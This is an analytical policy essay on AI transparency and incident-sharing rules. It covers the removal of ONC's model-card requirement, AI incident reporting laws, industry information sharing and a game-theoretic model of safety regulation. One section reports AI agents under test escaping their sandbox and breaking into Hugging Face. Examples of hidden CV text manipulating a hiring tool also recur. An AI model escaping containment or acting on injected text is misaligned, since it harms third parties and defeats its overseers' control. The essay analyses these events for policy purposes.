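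The duty was also weaker when the tool came from another company. ONC proposed to cover every predictive tool that the record software "enables or interfaces with". The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the final text dropped this wording, so HTI-1 did not cover tools that customers developed or installed outside the vendor's certified product. A vendor that bundled a start-up's sepsis alert into its own product had to supply the card, but neither company had to if the hospital bought the alert directly from the start-up and connected it to its records. The record software needed fields where the hospital could enter the attributes, but the hospital had to get them from the start-up first. Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* reports that ONC did not adopt its proposal for the software to show when another company's attributes were missing. Staff might therefore have seen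 an empty card without any warning that information was missing.

### From 34 criteria to 14

ONC proposed removing the model cards in a rule called HTI-5, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 29 December 2025, less than a year after the cards came into use. The proposal would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven, including the one for decision support. Record software would still have to let hospitals switch on predictive tools, but vendors would no longer have to explain those tools.

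ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026, and the Federal Register published it two days later. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC had "significantly scaled back its approach". The final rule removes 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. It keeps basic privacy and security requirements, as the American Hospital Association (AHA) had asked, but removes the model cards. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists three deletions: the source attributes, the risk-management duty, and the duty to keep reviewing and updating both.

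GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice from the US government's audit office, lists the rule's effective date as 28 December 2026, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. The model card requirement almost certainly ends on 28 December, because ONC's proposal tied its removal to the rule's general effective date and reserved 1 January for changes that depended on Medicare updating its own definitions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the final rule, also gives 28 December. Vendors must meet the requirement until then.

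### ONC's reasons and the replies

Nonalgorithmic summarises the reasons ONC gave in the final rule. ONC said that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare.

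In the proposal, ONC wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator has accessed, recorded, or modified" an attribute. It also said it knew of no hospital that had dropped a bad algorithm, or tested one on local data, because of a card.

This shows that nobody had published evidence of use, but hospitals may still have used the cards. They rarely publish their reasons for switching on a software feature. Elsewhere in the proposal, ONC does cite usage figures for some other functions, such as the 66 million medications that Epic customers reconciled with a tool for combining records. It gives no comparable count of how often people opened model cards, although vendors' software could presumably produce one. For its claim that most clinicians lack the time or training to use the cards, ONC cites an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, which represents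 the vendors. The association sent the letter less than four months after hospitals got the cards.

ONC also abandoned its forecast of the rule's benefits. In HTI-1, it had predicted that hospitals would use the cards to choose more accurate tools, and that better sepsis detection alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years. In HTI-5, it said it had found no evidence of these benefits. The forecast was probably too optimistic, since a hospital that reads about a mediocre sepsis alert may have no better one that works with its records. But less than one year of the ten-year period had passed, and no one seems to have designed a study to test the forecast.

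The savings from HTI-5 are also a forecast, which ONC puts at $108.1 million a year from 2027 onwards. In perpetuity, at a 7% annual discount rate, that is worth about $1.54 billion today ($108.1 million ÷ 0.07), close to ONC's published $1.55 billion. The figure covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the model cards cost. But HTI-1's upper estimate for sepsis averages $300 million a year. If the cards had achieved 36% of that, they would have matched HTI-5's entire expected annual savings.

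Makers of certified software had a stronger complaint, which was that they had to document their predictive tools while competitors selling similar tools outside certified software did not. The EHR Association called this "simply unacceptable". ONC agreed that the treatment was inconsistent but said it lacked the legal power to fix the problem. A start-up selling a stand-alone sepsis alert could therefore skip documentation that Epic had to produce. Removing the duty makes competition fairer, but leaves hospitals without a right to the information from either company.

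Two replies to ONC came on 27 February 2026. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Comments on ASTP/ONC Health Care Technology Interoperability Proposed Rule* (2026) supported much of HTI-5 but asked ONC to keep the cards. Hospitals had told the association that HTI-1 was one of the few standards that gave them information about AI tools when they were buying and installing them. The request matters because the AHA, with nearly 5,000 member organisations, represents the customers and welcomed other cuts in the same letter. The AHA did not say how many hospitals had used the cards or give an example of a decision that a card had changed.

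California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, objected to all of ONC's main reasons. The letter from the California Department of Justice (2026) draws on an inquiry into bias in healthcare algorithms that his office began in August 2022. Many of the hospitals it questioned relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased, and said that vendors kept important information behind "proprietary walls". Some had removed race from a tool's data but reported no check on whether that reduced bias, which it may not. The letter cites a 2019 study of an algorithm that chose patients for extra care according to their past medical costs. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.

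The findings from Bonta's office don't quite contradict ONC's claim that nobody used the cards, although the office presents them that way. The inquiry began more than two years before the cards existed, and it shows that hospitals needed the information, not that they read it once they had it. The letter also cites a March 2025 survey from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology firms, which has the same limitation. About 90% of the more than 150 members who replied rated AI transparency as important, but respondents could say so whether or not they would read the cards.

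ONC's reliance on other regulators is harder to defend. Many of the tools in record software fall outside the FDA's device review, as Nonalgorithmic and The Regulatory Review point out. For those tools, only the discrimination rule remains. It requires hospitals and other recipients of federal health funding to look for discrimination in the tools they use. Like the impact assessments in Colorado's 2024 act, this duty gives deployers a reason to ask their vendors questions but doesn't oblige the vendors to answer.

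### Useless, badly presented, or meant for somebody else?

ONC is surely right that a doctor treating a patient with suspected sepsis is unlikely to stop and read where the developer got its training data. That would show the cards were useless only if they were meant mainly for doctors in that situation.

A large majority of public comments opposed removal, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some argued that the cards' real readers were hospital governance, purchasing and safety teams. Michael Craige, who runs a company called Precoh, makes the same case in The Regulatory Review. He argues that the cards gave buyers a common minimum of information for comparing vendors and checking tools already in use, and that without them every hospital has to write its own questions for every algorithm.

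ONC had hoped for both kinds of reader. In its leaflet *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), it urged clinicians to tell hospital managers and vendors, "show me the source attributes!" It also said that each customer decides who can see the attributes, where and when. Some clinicians may therefore never have opened a card because their hospital had not given them access. If a hospital gave access only to the committee that approves new tools, few people would open the cards, but those people would decide whether the hospital uses the sepsis alert at all.

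The purchasing argument also has a gap, because HTI-1 made the 31 attributes available only to people who already used the software. A hospital still choosing between two vendors had a right only to the public risk summaries, unless the vendors chose to show it more. The cards would have helped most when a hospital that already had a vendor's record software was deciding whether to switch on one of that vendor's predictive tools. Hospitals make that decision often, but it is not quite the comparison between vendors that Craige describes.

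The cards may also have been badly presented. Thirty-one text entries are too many for a doctor in a hurry, and a committee would struggle to compare text across dozens of tools. Bonta argues in his letter that ONC should have revised the cards if hospitals found them difficult to use. Craige suggests publishing the attributes as machine-readable data with version numbers, so that a hospital's systems could check them continuously. The hospital would then get an automatic warning when the sepsis alert's accuracy figure changed or its annual update was overdue. This would address the complaint that nobody has time to read the cards, but vendors would have had more work.

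The evidence fits the second and third explanations better than the first. The hospitals' association asked to keep the cards, which suggests its members found some value in them. But ONC was right that nobody had documented a benefit. Before removing the requirement, it could have asked a sample of hospital committees whether a card had ever changed a decision, and asked vendors for their access logs.

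### What vendors supplied and what hospitals tested

A card can help only if the vendor fills it in properly. *Low Adherence to Model Reporting Guidelines* (2022) gives some idea of what vendors provided before HTI-1. It combined 15 sets of guidelines for reporting clinical prediction models into a list of 220 items, then checked the documentation for 12 widely used Epic models against that list. The documentation for the median model covered 39% of the applicable items. At least half of the documents lacked details, such as external validation and results by age, sex or ethnicity, that a hospital needs to judge whether a tool will work for its own patients.

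HTI-1 covered several of these missing items, but it did not guarantee good answers. *Electronic Health Record Developer Adherence to Federal AI Risk Transparency Requirements*, a preprint, examined the risk information that 35 developers had to publish. The information was inconsistent and often incomplete, yet all 35 had certificates stating that they met the requirements. The certifying bodies evidently accepted incomplete answers. Hospitals' committees may have had little use for the published summaries because they contained little information.

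These two studies do not show whether HTI-1 improved disclosure. The first covers one vendor's documentation of individual models, and the second covers many vendors' public summaries of how they manage risk. They suggest that open-ended questions can get answers with little detail even when the law requires disclosure, as happened with the voluntary GovAI FactSheets.

Hospitals can also test a tool themselves. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 technology survey, which 2,425 hospitals answered, 61% of those using predictive models said they had checked them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had checked them for bias. These figures are self-reported and predate the cards. The roughly two in five hospitals that had not checked their models' accuracy depended most on what the vendor told them.

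A hospital can also record how often its staff overrule a tool. Medicare's trial of AI in approving treatment requests, known as WISeR, shows what such a record can reveal. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians' review. The reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the software had not (22 of every 38). No model card written before the trial could have contained that figure. Outsiders know it only because the government kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued to obtain them.

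### What may survive the removal

No big vendor seems to have announced that it will keep supplying model cards. The EHR Association (2026) said on the day of the final rule that it was pleased with several of ONC's changes, but did not mention the cards. Vendors could use CHAI's voluntary card, which CHAI deployed in 36 health systems in 2025, according to Bonta's letter.

Vendors have already built the screens and written the text, so leaving them in place would cost little. ONC made a similar argument about the list of patients' implanted devices. It expected vendors to keep that feature after its removal from the certification criteria, because taking it out would cost money and annoy customers. But a model card goes out of date whenever the vendor retrains the tool, while an implant list stays useful as long as staff enter new devices. The most likely loss is therefore that vendors stop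 updating the cards. In 2028 a hospital might open the card for its sepsis alert and find accuracy figures for a version the vendor replaced a year earlier.

Hospitals could prevent this by contract, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to require the attributes at purchase and again with every update. Large health systems can probably get such a term, but vendors may charge smaller ones for it. The AHA raised that concern about other functions that ONC wanted to remove, warning that vendors often charge extra for anything outside the certification baseline.

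Unlike a regulatory pause, HTI-5 sets no date for the duty to return, so vendors have less reason to keep their documents current, and information should disappear faster in hospitals than under a pause. But vendors of hospital software had already done the work to comply, whereas many vendors of hiring tools in the EU may have prepared nothing before the postponement, leaving less information to preserve. Evidence that hospital vendors kept their cards in 2027 would therefore not show that vendors in the EU went on preparing theirs.

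The period between the proposal and the removal is closer to a pause. The duty applied for all of 2026, but vendors knew that ONC wanted to end it. If they stopped updating their cards after December 2025, that would be good evidence that expecting a weaker rule reduces sharing even while the rule is in force. A hospital could check whether updates stopped by looking at the dates and version numbers of the cards in its own software.

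Researchers could also repeat the 2022 study of Epic's 12 models, scoring the documentation once before 28 December and again a year later. Together with the 2022 scores, these would cover the periods before, during and after the duty, for the same vendor and largely the same questions. Researchers would need to account for other changes over those years, such as Epic's overhaul of its sepsis model in 2022. They would have to do the first new scoring soon, because vendors may change or delete the cards once the duty ends.

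## Sharing information about incidents and threats

A model card contains only what the vendor knew when writing it, so firms need other ways to share news of later faults and attacks. The law sometimes requires a firm to report an incident to a public authority, and firms also warn one another voluntarily. A government can suspend a reporting duty, and it can also let the legal protection for voluntary warnings expire, as the United States did in 2025.

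### Reporting an incident and sharing a warning

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. The Forum is an industry body, launched in July 2023, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In incident reporting, a firm must notify a particular authority by a deadline after an event that meets a set definition, and the information normally flows one way. In information sharing, firms continuously exchange findings, before anything has gone wrong, because each expects to learn from the others. Sharing therefore depends on trust, and the Forum warns that it soon loses its value if firms fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage.

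Suppose hidden text in a CV pushes an unqualified applicant to the top of the CV tool's shortlist, but a recruiter notices in time. Reporting laws probably don't cover this, because nobody was harmed. Other vendors that use the same model would still want to know. The Forum thinks near misses like this should be shared through voluntary channels, since a duty to report all of them could make the serious cases harder to notice.

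The Forum also wants governments to keep the two systems apart, because companies would tell each other less if warning another firm about a weakness could trigger a reporting duty. It also asks for deadlines that leave time for analysis, because early reports can be wrong. California's law solves this last problem easily by letting developers file a short, plain statement and amend it later. The Forum's members are among the companies that would have to file reports, so its preference for narrow definitions is unsurprising.

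### The agreement among six large developers

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share safety information with one another. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the arrangement as voluntary. The Forum has tried it out among six firms: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These firms compete, so the Forum had to build a legal framework that protects their intellectual property and complies with competition law.

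The agreement lets firms share three kinds of information: vulnerabilities, such as ways to get round a model's safeguards; threats, such as signs that somebody is trying to break into a model or manipulate it; and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make a biological weapon. The hidden text in the CV might count as a vulnerability, but a tendency to rank older applicants lower almost certainly would not, because the agreement is meant for the most serious risks of the most advanced models.

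Deployers and buyers are not parties to the agreement. Amazon and Microsoft also host models for other companies, so the host in the CV example could receive a warning as a member, but the vendor and the employer could not. Warning customers is not among the nine uses of shared information that the Forum permits, which include better safeguards, model testing and plans for handling incidents. A host might therefore strengthen its defences but not be free to tell the vendor why. The vendor would benefit if the fix reached its model, but it would not learn that somebody may have manipulated last month's rankings.

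The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and safety protocols. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete security improvements, which is plausible but hard for outsiders to check. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment, points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how anyone enforces it. The Forum hopes to add other developers and explore sharing with governments. It also plans to distribute safety tools more widely, which could help vendors but would not give them the warnings that members exchange.

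### What the reporting laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, notes that the law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, applies to high-risk systems such as hiring tools, not to models themselves.

| Law | What triggers a report | Who must be told | Deadline |
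|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury after a loss of control or a theft of model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | The state | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred |
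| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027 and follows California's model. From 2028 it adds annual independent audits, which might reveal incidents that a developer should have reported.

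In AGORA's text of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The duty applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A CV tool that rejects older applicants would not come near this threshold. Those rejections might well count as a serious incident under Article 73, because age discrimination can breach laws protecting fundamental rights, but the Article 73 duty probably won't cover hiring tools until the EU's high-risk rules start in December 2027.

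A deployer is unlikely to learn about an incident from a report to California. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. The state may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but SB 53 does not require it to warn businesses that use the model. According to CalMatters (2025), even legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary, but only with anonymised and combined information. If a developer reports an incident in February 2027, a vendor using its model might read about it in January 2028, without learning which model was involved.

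The vendor could send California its own report, because SB 53 lets members of the public do so. But the office is only required to review reports from developers. It "may" review those from the public, and it doesn't have to reply to the sender.

The EU Act does more for deployers. Under Article 26, an employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under Article 20, a provider that has to correct, withdraw or recall a non-compliant system must inform its deployers where applicable. Once these duties apply, information about an incident could therefore pass from the employer to the vendor, and from the vendor to all its customers. A second vendor whose tool uses the same model would still not be told unless the developer or an authority warned it. Article 55 already requires developers of the most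 capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, but not to vendors.

A warning to customers could be short enough to give attackers little help. If it named the model, the affected dates and the kind of task, a vendor would know enough to pause its tool and rerun its tests.

### Who told whom about the Hugging Face break-in

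Hugging Face runs a platform where developers publish and download AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the platform. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date | Notice | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI tells JFrog, a software supplier, about a flaw in a product it uses | Private |
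| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown party, having also told the police | Public blog post |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data | Customer enquiry |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its own agents were probably involved | Direct contact |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | Public blog post |
| 28 July | OpenAI says it is notifying the owners of other services whose accounts its agents used | Direct contact, then public update |

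Hugging Face learned who was responsible a week after the break-in ended on 13 July. OpenAI did not know either when it wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer that might have been a victim. It investigated its agents only after an alert on its own systems two days later. Each company held part of the evidence, and they made the connection by comparing their findings. It probably helped that Hugging Face had published before it knew the cause, because OpenAI already knew there was an incident to compare with its own.

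OpenAI had also failed to pass on warnings internally. According to its report, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission, but in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not understand the significance of what the agents were doing. A law that counts the reporting deadline from when a developer discovers an incident may not produce a prompt warning if the staff who see the first signs don't recognise them as an incident.

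Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is an example of a useful public notice issued while the facts were incomplete. It advised users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity, promised to contact affected parties directly, and gave an address for questions. Hugging Face also shared information upstream, telling commercial model providers that their models had refused to help it analyse the attack because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

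None of these notices was a report under SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a second reason, that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The law's text is narrower. It excludes deception of the developer during a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill. California might have argued that the exclusion didn't apply, but it would also have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased a catastrophic risk. KQED adds that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, so the government heard about the break-in without relying on a legal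 duty to report.

A vendor whose product ran on GPT-5.6 Sol could learn of the incident from OpenAI's public statement, which named it as one of the models involved (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI explained there that it had reduced the model's usual refusals for the test. According to the later technical report, a model's tendency to attack computer systems during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's own software and system prompt. That is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but a vendor that rents the model and writes its own instructions cannot assume the same reduction in its product. It would have to ask OpenAI for a figure for its kind of use, or test the product itself.

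Outsiders know a good deal about this incident largely because OpenAI chose to cooperate. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour, but only between 26 June and 13 July, and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. California's attorney general later used a subpoena. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control and had made 27 public. If that is right, customers had public information on at most about a third of the incidents.

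California may now widen its definition. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted a stronger version of a law it had once opposed. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) describes lawmakers who want to review the law less than a year after it took effect. A lower threshold would give the state more reports, but deployers would benefit only if the state or the developer also had to warn them.

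### The lapse of the 2015 cybersecurity law

The United States has encouraged voluntary warnings about cyberattacks since Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Lawyers often call the act CISA 2015, but it is separate from the agency CISA. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* explains, Congress wanted firms to share information with the government and each other so that everyone would understand the threats better.

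Sharing is voluntary under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lowers the legal risk for firms that share. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* lists limits on liability, an exemption from public-records requests, and a rule that sharing information does not automatically waive legal privilege, the right to keep lawyers' advice confidential. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* also lists protection related to regulators' use of the information. In return, firms must follow privacy rules, such as removing personal data unrelated to the threat.

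These protections cover information about cyber threats and defences. They would not cover a vendor's warning to others about age bias, but they might cover a warning about hidden text in CVs, since the text is an attempt to manipulate a computer system.

The Act had a ten-year limit and expired on 30 September 2025. Congress restored it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again until the president signed another renewal on 3 February. That renewal ran until 30 September 2026 and, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, applied retroactively from the original expiry date. In September a stopgap spending law moved the end date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December the House introduced another short extension (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get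 a brief reprieve*). Unless that bill or another became law, the protections would end on 11 December.

Firms could still share information during the first lapse, but the law's protections would not apply to exchanges after 30 September, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* advised companies to keep reviewing their practices even after the November extension, in case the law changed again.

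Nobody seems to have published a count of how much sharing fell during those six weeks. A count would also be hard to interpret, because the lapse coincided with a federal government shutdown. If firms sent the government fewer warnings in October 2025, they may have worried about lawsuits, or fewer officials may have been at work to receive them. Warnings between private firms would be a better measure, since they lost the same protection but did not depend on government staff.

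### Why losing a protection differs from losing a duty

The delays in Europe and Colorado suspended duties, so firms that would have shared information only because the law required it no longer had to. Firms with their own reasons to share could carry on. The lapse of the 2015 Act, by contrast, made sharing riskier for firms that wanted to do it.

A hypothetical vendor spends $500 of staff time on each warning it shares and expects to receive useful warnings worth $2,000 in return. It shares without any legal duty, so suspending a duty to share would not change its behaviour. But if losing the Act's protection adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 million lawsuit to each warning, the expected cost of a warning rises by $5,000 and the vendor stops sharing.

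The second vendor also spends $500 but expects only $200 in return. It shares only if the law requires it and the expected penalty for not sharing is more than $300. Suspending that duty would stop it from sharing. Letting a protection for voluntary sharing lapse would not affect it, because it never shared voluntarily. Suspending a duty therefore mainly stops reluctant firms from sharing, while letting a protection lapse mainly stops cooperative ones.

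The real increase in risk may have been much smaller than in this example, and a large bank with experienced lawyers could probably have managed it. A small software company might have told its engineers to stop sending warnings until its lawyer had assessed the risk.

If a disclosure duty is suspended, customers still have the documents they received earlier, but warnings about attacks lose their value quickly. A firm that needed a warning in October 2025 gains nothing from receiving it in February. The retroactive renewal may have protected firms that shared warnings despite the risk, but it could not replace the warnings that others had decided not to send. It might make firms more willing to share during the next lapse if they expect Congress to backdate the protection again.

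Repeated short renewals can discourage sharing even while the Act is in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) says they make it hard for companies to plan. Each of the three extensions Congress passed by September 2026 protected firms for less than eight months. A company deciding whether to build a system for exchanging warnings has to consider whether the system's legal basis will expire before it is set up.

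### Whether firms that share should have legal protection

A firm that warns others about a threat takes on risk itself. Without legal protection, the CV vendor's lawyers have good reason to advise against disclosing the hidden text. Protection costs the government little and does not force anyone to disclose anything. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, banks, utilities and other industries want the protection extended until 2035, and the Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a renewal of several years.

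Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will accept a long renewal of the law only if it includes a provision on speech. The stalemate is therefore poor evidence that the law's protection doesn't work.

Other objections are stronger. A firm could use a protected channel to avoid telling the public about a fault, by telling a few peers and treating the matter as closed. Limits on what regulators may do with shared information could also make it harder to act against a careless company. And contracts are enough for some firms. The Frontier Model Forum's members have an agreement written for AI risks, though they are among the richest companies in the world and could afford a year of legal work on it.

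The effect of a law that protects disclosure depends largely on whether it protects the warning or the fault behind it. If the developer learns that its model ranks older applicants lower and warns every vendor, the law could prevent anyone from suing the developer for sending the warning. It could also stop a rejected applicant from using the warning as an admission of fault, while leaving the developer's test results and logs available as evidence. The applicant could still win, and the developer would have less reason to keep quiet. Similarly, plaintiffs in US courts generally cannot prove that a company was negligent by showing that it fixed a hazard after an accident.

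This kind of protection would not excuse a company that misled the public. California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, based partly on incidents the company had not published. OpenAI might answer that a firm that discloses 27 incidents should not be worse off than one that discloses none. A law could address that concern by protecting each honest disclosure without protecting false claims about undisclosed incidents.

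For AI products, the protection should probably depend on the firm also warning affected customers, in general terms if the details would help an attacker. The 2015 Act protects a firm that warns only the government or its peers, so customers may never hear about the threat. Under a new law with this condition, the developer in the CV example would be protected for telling rival developers about the hidden text only if it also told the vendor, or asked the host to pass on the warning if it didn't know who the vendor was.

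## A game-theoretic model of safety rules for one firm or both

A safety rule for one firm in a supply chain can change how much safety work the other firms do. If a law makes the CV tool's vendor responsible for the safety of the finished tool, the developer of the underlying model may do less, because the vendor will have to make up the difference. Pausing the law could then affect the developer as well as the vendor.

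Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) use game theory to study this problem in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They model each firm as caring only about profit and anticipating the other's choices. They find that a weak safety rule for the vendor alone can make the product less safe than no rule would. Well-chosen rules for both firms can make the product safer and increase both firms' profits.

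### The players and the order of moves

The model has a general-purpose developer, G, and a "domain specialist", D, which adapts G's AI model to a particular use. In the CV example, D is the vendor, not the deployer. Each firm can invest in performance, which makes the product more useful, and in safety, which makes harm less likely or less severe.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | Safety of the model when G hands it over |
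| β₁ | Safety of the finished product, after D's work |
| α₀, α₁ | Performance at the same two points |
| δ | G's share of the revenue; D gets 1 − δ |
| θG | Minimum safety the regulator requires of G's model |
| θD | Minimum safety the regulator requires of the finished product |

The regulator first announces both minimums, or "floors". G then chooses α₀ and β₀. D sees these values and decides how far to raise them, but it cannot lower either. Finally, the firms divide the product's revenue. Either firm can withdraw at its turn if it expects a loss, and then both earn nothing.

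*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes a simpler game about safety alone. The firms' profits in that game are:

- G earns δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- D earns (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of final safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the firms' costs. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so D does not pay again for the safety G has already added. The 2026 paper uses the same form of cost for safety and performance together.

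### How a floor of 0.4 lowers safety from 0.5

Suppose the firms share revenue equally (δ = 0.5) and *r*, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1. Revenue then equals final safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

With no rule, D gets 0.5 for each unit of safety it adds. If it adds *x*, it gains 0.5*x* − *x*², which is highest at *x* = 0.25. This is D's best choice whatever G has done. G knows that D will add 0.25, so it faces the same calculation and also adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each firm earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

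Suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.4, less than the 0.5 the firms already reach, and requires nothing of G. If G still adds 0.25, it earns 0.1875 as before. If G adds nothing, D has to supply the whole 0.4 or leave the market. D would comply, since that earns it 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.4² = 0.04 and leaving earns it nothing. G would then earn 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 at no cost. Since 0.2 is more than 0.1875, G adds nothing and safety falls to 0.4.

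Laufer and his colleagues call this free-riding. Without the rule, it would not benefit G, because D would add only its usual 0.25 and G would earn 0.125. With the floor, G can cut its own work because it knows D must make up the difference.

In this example, G gains from free-riding when half the floor is more than 0.1875, which requires a floor above 0.375. A lower floor changes nothing. A floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the level of the floor, so the weakest rules in that range reduce safety the most. A floor of 0.38, for instance, reduces it by 24%. A floor above 0.5 cannot reduce safety, because D must then exceed the old level to sell the product.

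### Why both firms can gain from stricter rules

Suppose instead that the regulator requires a safety level of 0.5 from G and 1.0 from the finished product. Each firm adds 0.5 at a cost of 0.25, so the product is twice as safe as it was with no rule. Revenue is 1.0, so each firm receives 0.5 and earns 0.25 after costs, a third more than the 0.1875 it earned with no rule.

The firms could not reach this result just by promising each other to add 0.5. Once G had added 0.5, D would earn 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, compared with 0.25 if it matched G. G would be left with 0.125. G can foresee this, so it adds only 0.25. This happens because each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half the revenue from it. The rule acts as a "commitment device", because each firm can invest knowing that the other must do so too.

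G and D might not need the regulator to set a minimum level of safety work if they could write one into their contract and enforce it. Proving a breach would be difficult, though, if neither could measure the other's work. Laufer and colleagues let the firms agree only on fixed percentages of revenue, and they acknowledge that other contracts could work better.

The table applies the paper's formulas to five sets of floors in the safety-only game.

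| Floors | G adds | D adds | Final safety | G earns | D earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 for the product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 for G | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 1.0 for the product | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for G, 1.0 for the product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The fourth row shows that a strict rule for D alone can raise safety but leave D with no profit. G adds just enough to stop D from withdrawing and keeps all the gains.

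### When the results hold

Laufer and his colleagues prove that backfiring is possible in every game of this kind, with quadratic costs and shared revenue, in which both firms would invest in safety and performance without a rule. The condition for this concerns cαβ, the extra cost of improving both at once. For each firm it must satisfy

cαβ < min(√(cαα·cββ), cαα·rβ/rα, cββ·rα/rβ),

where cαα and cββ are the costs of improving performance and safety separately, and rα and rβ are the revenue each brings in. In other words, improving both must not be so expensive that a firm gives up on one of them. If firms would not invest in safety anyway, a rule cannot reduce it.

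The published theorem puts the harmful floor just below β₀, the level G reaches without a rule. This seems to be a misprint for β₁, the final level, which the argument for the theorem uses. In the worked example, a floor just below 0.25 would change nothing, because G would earn 0.125 by free-riding, less than the 0.1875 it earns by adding its usual 0.25.

A rule for G alone does not backfire, because it doesn't force D to make up for a cut by G. In the example, D adds 0.25 on top of whatever G supplies, so raising G's floor above 0.25 raises final safety by the same amount. But in the safety-only game, G would lose money and leave the market if its floor were above about 0.68.

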